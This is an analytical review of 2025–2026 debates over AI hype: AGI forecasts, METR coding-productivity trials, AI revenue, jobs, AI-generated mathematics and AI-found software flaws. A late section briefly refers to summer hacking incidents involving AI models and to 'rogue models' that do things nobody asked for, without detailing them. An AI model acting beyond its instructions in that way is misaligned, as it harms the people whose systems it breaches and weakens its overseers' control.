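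Legg, who once saw no need to define AGI, has since put a probability on a version of it. Digg reported in November 2026 that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. People can score that forecast, although a single outcome can't refute a probability. One common rule counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Legg would lose 0.35², or about 0.12, if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent loses 0.25. The scoring works only if everyone agrees beforehand on what Minimal AGI is.

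### Whether believers' psychology matters

The website Mind Matters welcomed the essay and added that "fame and fortune lie in spinning the tale that terrifies". Motives and magical thinking affect how much weight a person's word deserves. If a group would be equally likely to believe in AGI whether or not it was coming, the ratio P(belief | coming) / P(belief | not coming) is 1, and by Bayes' rule, learning that the group believes should not change anyone's estimate of how likely AGI is. If Heaven is right about the psychology, readers should discount Sutskever's conviction and Altman's promises.

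They should not discount a test result or a working program for the same reason, because those don't depend on what anyone hopes. The same reasoning applies to critics, some of whom also have reputations and audiences to protect. The essay quotes the ethicist Shannon Vallor, who says "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is near and inevitable. The rise from 27 to 57 in two years was some evidence about direction, though poor evidence about dates.

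*Hype Correction* included interviews with some of the people Heaven was describing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, an outside contributor to the series, introduces these interviews, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Stuart Russell and others explain why they remained worried. Their concern does not depend on AGI being imminent. A one-in-ten chance of a disaster within 20 years would be reason enough to prepare, and a disappointing product launch hardly changes that probability.

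### GPT-5 and the pace of progress

Heaven also wrote the lead essay of *Hype Correction*, which argues that LLMs are not everything, that AI is not a quick fix, that the boom may be a bubble, and that ChatGPT was neither the beginning nor the end of AI. Low (2025) reposted the essay with an approving introduction in *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025*. The other pieces in the series include a profile of Altman in his own words by the staff reporter James O'Donnell and a guide to the possible bubble by the freelancer Alex Heath. The series was a finalist for an Online Journalism Award for AI reporting by a medium-sized newsroom. According to Aspen Digital (2026), the winners in that category were Hearst Connecticut Media Group, for work on teenagers and chatbot relationships, and The Verge, for work on the hidden labor behind AI.

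Heaven treated the launch of GPT-5 as the turning point. Altman had advertised a "PhD-level expert in anything", but the model seemed to be more of the same. Heaven quoted the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, who said that the era of "boundary-breaking advancements is over" and compared LLMs to the yearly Samsung phone. Heaven wrote that updates to the technology were "no longer the step changes they once were".

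Heaven then warned that it would be rash to dismiss AI because companies had oversold it, and noted that OpenAI had released the reasoning models o1 and o3 not long before GPT-5. GPT-5 was a modest step up from those models but a large one from GPT-4. Kelsey Piper was blunter that month, writing in the subtitle of *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (Piper, 2025) that AI "isn't going away or even slowing down".

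The strongest evidence that Piper was right comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining benchmark results had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

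The estimate is uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The least favorable analysis of the benchmarks gives the lowest figure, 1.1, which is still an acceleration.

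Forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Heaven's sentence about step changes wrongly suggested that progress was slowing, though it could still be literally true, since companies that release models more often can make more progress overall in smaller steps.

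Heaven's claim that LLMs are obviously "not the doorway" to AGI is harder to assess. Heaven supported it with Sutskever's remark that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and compared this to learning a thousand algebra problems without learning how to solve algebra problems in general. That comparison looks weak now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, as Todd notes. But Sutskever's broader point could still hold, because a model may need far more examples than a person to reach the same level. Either way, "obvious" was too strong, especially since Heaven had argued in October that nobody agrees on what AGI is.

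### What the 95 percent figure counted

In July 2025, MIT researchers published a study that AI critics cited for months. *the coming ai bust* (2025) quotes its main claim, that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment in generative AI.

Heaven explained why the 95 percent figure means less than it appears to. It counted companies that had tried to introduce custom-built AI systems but had not expanded them beyond the pilot stage after six months. A pilot that expanded in the eighth month would have counted as a failure, and so would one that saved some money but stayed small. The figure also left out employees' use of personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, which occurred at around 90 percent of the companies surveyed. The researchers did not measure what that use was worth. The study therefore supports the claim that official projects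 were slow to spread, but not the claim of "zero value".

Heaven took a similar lesson from research by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, failed at many simple workplace jobs on their own but did much better when they worked with people who knew the job. The result suits Upwork's business, though that does not make it wrong.

Heaven also cited the US Census Bureau and Stanford University for the claim that business use of AI was stalling. Overall spending on AI has since risen sharply. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, when expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by December. It remains unclear whether adoption stalled among ordinary businesses, because a small group of heavy users, such as software companies, can account for much of the spending.

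### The coding trial

For the series, Edd Gent reported on whether AI makes programmers more productive. MIT Technology Review described the findings as surprising and contrary to conventional wisdom. Much of the wider debate drew on one experiment by METR.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then estimated

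*S* = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The result was +19 percent. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

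The study randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, which avoids the common problem of people saving AI for easy jobs. It also fixed the tasks in advance, so nobody could look productive by writing longer code. Its limits are the small number of programmers and the unusual setting: they knew their projects very well, the projects had high standards, and only 44 percent of them had used Cursor before. The researchers said the result did not mean that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help.

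Later AI models probably sped programmers up. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group. With AI, those 10 took an estimated 18 percent less time to complete tasks (confidence interval for the change in time, −38 to +9 percent), and the newcomers took 4 percent less (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

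The experiment had also become hard to run. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said of working the old way, "my head's going to explode". These are the people and tasks most likely to show large gains, so METR concluded that the true speedup was probably greater than its estimate, but it couldn't determine by how much.

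The most durable finding may be the gap between how fast people felt they were working and how fast they actually worked. That gap is a reason to be careful with surveys like the one in Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, where most of more than 300 developers described a large change in how they work. One engineer guessed that a week's task now took two days. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that developers release more software with AI, but also work longer hours and fix more problems after release. Timing each task would miss those extra hours and fixes. The slowdown measured in 2025 was real for the tools and people studied, but by 2026 it no longer described the typical effect.

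### Revenue and the bubble

Heaven's third point was that the boom might be a bubble, and that if it was, the kind of bubble mattered. The housing bubble of 2008 left little but debt and overpriced property, while the dot-com bubble left cables and a few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that became giants. Heaven worried about circular deals in which the chipmaker Nvidia pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays Nvidia. The investor Glenn Hutchins was less worried, because almost every data center had a solvent customer under contract, often Microsoft.

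In the same passage, Heaven wrote that "there's no real business model for LLMs right now". That claim now looks wrong. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. Companies and individuals are clearly willing to pay for LLMs, and what they pay nearly covers Anthropic's operating costs.

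It is unclear whether revenue will cover the cost of the race. Fortune also put Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford that only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. Anthropic's growth then slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter. So Heaven was wrong about the business model, but whether there is a bubble is still an open question, and the sums at stake are much larger than they were in 2025.

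### Lawyers and jobs

Michelle Kim, a reporting fellow, asked in the series whether a chatbot that could pass the bar exam would replace lawyers. The magazine summarized Kim's answer as "not yet, and maybe not ever". "Not yet" was a reasonable reading of 2025, but "maybe not ever" can't be proved wrong, because "maybe" allows for either outcome.

Heaven was less careful when he wrote that AI "cannot replace humans", though he acknowledged in the same passage that AI's effect on jobs may change. Altman had predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Heaven was right that this had not happened on the scale promised. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared by October 2026.

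The next month, Axios reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The study attributed the gap to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. Companies using AI in place of junior staff could well produce this effect. But white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when chatbots were far less capable than they are now, so something else must explain at least the early part of the decline.

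## The 2026 dispute over AI mathematics and hacking claims

On September 22, 2026, MIT Technology Review published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an opinion piece by outside contributors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender is an academic linguist.

They were responding to a series of announcements. At the end of April, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. A hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then occurred, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents with their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced mathematical breakthroughs. Finally, an engineer leaving Anthropic warned that both companies were heading straight for self-improving superintelligence, a hypothetical system that outperforms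 people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Gebru and Bender argued that all this was just marketing, not a series of real breakthroughs. They said that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked and that the hacking incidents mainly showed poor security. They also objected to phrases such as "rogue models", which in their view shift responsibility from companies to products. These claims need different evidence, and some have held up better than others.

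### The unit distance problem

People had good reason to distrust OpenAI's announcements about mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had solved 10 open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found solutions that others had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the Erdős problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

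Seven months later the company had a real solution. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more, and Erdős increased the number further by shrinking the grid. Two grid points that lie *a* steps apart in one direction and *b* steps in the other are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², the distance √65 occurs in 16 directions. If the grid shrinks until that distance becomes 1, each point far from the edge has 16 neighbors at distance 1.

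Larger grids have room for numbers with more of these sums, which gives about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs for some constant *C*. The exponent falls toward 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + *δ*</sup> pairs for some fixed *δ* > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

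Erdős had in effect stayed in one number system and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, then projected the resulting high-dimensional patterns onto the plane.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and discussed it in Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They had no doubt it was correct but differed over how original it was. Bloom was a little less surprised after learning that the model had found a counterexample, and that it was a "natural, albeit highly non-trivial" generalization of Erdős's grid. Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guessed that this one needed few. The most useful hint might have been to look for a counterexample, since almost everyone believed the conjecture.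 Arul Shankar, however, thought the result showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

The low hint count does not mean the proof was obvious. Sawin explained that the most obvious way to generalize the grid gives the same bound for every number system, so nothing suggests that using a sequence of number systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to build a counterexample, warned that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

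So the work combined old ideas in a new way, as a lot of good human mathematics does. By the start of August, at least five follow-up papers had built on it. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin and two coauthors showed that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

### The August and September announcements

The complaint about novelty fits OpenAI's next release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, much better. The paper presented results from an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model and put the total cost of the tokens (the text fragments the model reads and writes) at roughly $2,000. The company initially said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

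Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* said that was wrong for two of the most exciting results. One concerns how tightly balls can fit together in a space of 1,000 dimensions or more. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the paper presented the argument as original. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing it. The other result is that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, but that a "big PR machine" did not care about being fully accurate. OpenAI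 corrected its wording.

Gebru and Bender were literally right here, because OpenAI had overstated the novelty of its work. But the experts objected to only two of the ten results, and they recognized only part of the method as old. The existence of a non-sofic group was still a new result. Andreas Thom, who had coauthored the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

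Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said in its announcement how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, and asked to see the prompts. Without a count of attempts, the ten successes are weak evidence of how reliable the model is.

A dispute over credit followed in September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids with friction. The proof addressed whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Córdoba told Quanta Magazine, although many expected one in the frictionless Euler equations.

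The night before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had found a blow-up for the Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method for the full problem. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, denied this. Bubeck said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by completely different means, though its solution to the full problem did use a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's model deserves less credit for the idea, but this would not affect whether the theorem is true.

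### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, two weeks after the opinion piece appeared, OpenAI published far more mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in the release. OpenAI reported 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

Forty-two percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues noted that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and they judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

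This time OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which means it succeeded on roughly 9 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company had taken advice on how to publish from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study, and it released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. Leech and colleagues found that it released the prompts only for those ten.

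In May, Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because a computer might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Only 78 of the October results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples.

One of the most important concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and carries a $1 million prize. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, all of its zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part runs from 0 to 1. The hypothesis says that these other zeros all lie on the strip's center line, where the real part is ½. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September that an unreleased version of Claude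 had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the problem.

In the October release, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver. As a result, the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had expected such a powerful partial result before a proof of the full hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

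Gebru and Bender could not have known about these results in September, and their complaint was about the summer's publicity. But anyone who took it as a guide to what AI could do in mathematics was badly misled within weeks. The narrower point about methods also became harder to defend. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Other results still mostly combined existing methods. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two such methods compatible, although it also contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

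### What the proofs show about intelligence

A proof can be correct without using new methods, and neither correctness nor novelty establishes that a system has general intelligence. Correctness is the easiest of the three to settle. Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and people must check that the formal statement is the one they meant. That is easy for the zeta result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. Experts who agree about every line of a proof can still disagree about how new the proof is.

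The proofs are better evidence of intelligence than exam scores in one respect, because a model cannot have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI also said that the model behind the unit distance result was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics. This is strong evidence that LLMs can reason through long, unfamiliar arguments, which many earlier critics doubted. Gowers thought that any remaining human advantage in mathematics would probably be greater efficiency, not an ability that AI lacks entirely.

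Failure matters less in mathematics than in most fields, though, because a checker can pick out the proofs that work. A model that fails on ten problems out of eleven can still be extremely useful there, but it would be much less useful in a job where nobody can tell which answers are good. The proofs therefore leave open whether LLMs will lead to AGI, which Heaven had denied in *Hype Correction*.

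### AI-found software flaws

The claim that a hacking incident mainly showed poor security is partly a truism, since every successful break-in needs a weakness. Better defenses might well have prevented the summer's incidents, but poor security does not show how skilled the attacker was. To judge that, investigators would have to establish whether ordinary tools or a less capable model would have got in just as easily.

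The wider record shows that AI is very good at finding security flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports over 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

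Finding a flaw does not necessarily lead to harm, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. That is somewhat reassuring, but if the number of flaws found doubles and the share stays the same, the number exploited doubles too.

Repairs are much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had been fixed. Some of the reports were probably too recent for anyone to have dealt with them, and a flaw can be real even if its repair is slow.

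These numbers support Gebru and Bender's emphasis on ordinary security work, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. They also count against treating Anthropic's boast about Mythos as mere marketing, because a tool that finds flaws faster than people can fix them makes poor security more dangerous.

### Who is responsible for a "rogue model"

Bender had been objecting to humanlike descriptions of AI for some time. In June, Bender and Nanna Inie had published advice on avoiding them in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The September piece connected such language to accountability. According to the summary above Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), calling software "superintelligent" or "rogue" advertises a company's product as superhuman and helps the company avoid answering for its own actions.

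This argument holds even if the mathematics is original. If a model is as capable as its maker says, the company still decided to build it, test it and connect it to other systems, and it had more reason to take precautions than the maker of a less capable product. Impressive proofs therefore strengthen the case for holding companies responsible. Green's objection to hype in *Deconstructing AI Hype* also applies even when the companies' claims are accurate.

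However, describing what a model did need not excuse anyone. Engineers need to distinguish a model that followed a bad instruction from one that did something nobody asked for, because the two problems need different fixes. "Rogue" is a poor word for the second kind, since it suggests an employee who has defied an innocent employer. OpenAI used better language in its August post on mathematics, saying that its system had generated the arguments and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Miller, too, accused OpenAI of plagiarism, not Astra. Gebru and Bender's suggestion that companies choose humanlike language to escape blame is harder to establish, because people also talk this way about cars and printers.

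Others thought the summer's news called for alarm. Eight days before the magazine ran the piece, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), with the words "be afraid, and regulate aggressively" in its subheading. Gebru and Bender instead urged policymakers to listen to independent experts and not let the companies' sense of urgency rush them. But policymakers can regulate a company firmly without deciding whether its product is close to superintelligence.

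### Disliking AI and using it

Heaven wrote about public attitudes toward AI in the October 5 staff essay *People really hate AI, so why can't they get enough?* It opens with the head of Springboards, a start-up building LLMs meant to give more varied answers, wondering whether the company even likes what it is doing. Heaven sympathized, describing AI as a technology distorted by hype, steered by zealots and now impossible to escape.

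Heaven cited a Pew Research Center finding that more US adults expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively, and that the young are especially pessimistic. In a Gallup poll from May 2026, 71 percent of US adults opposed a new AI data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a new nuclear power plant. Yet half of US adults now use chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023.

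Heaven thinks people dislike the way companies push AI on them more than they dislike the technology. He also thinks regulation and alternative products could still give consumers some influence, more than they have had over social media. His explanation is plausible, but the polls don't establish it. Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still object to a nearby data center because of its noise or electricity use, and some people use AI mainly because their employer expects it. The growth in use makes it hard to argue that AI is only hype, but the polls show that finding a product useful has not made people trust the industry behind it.
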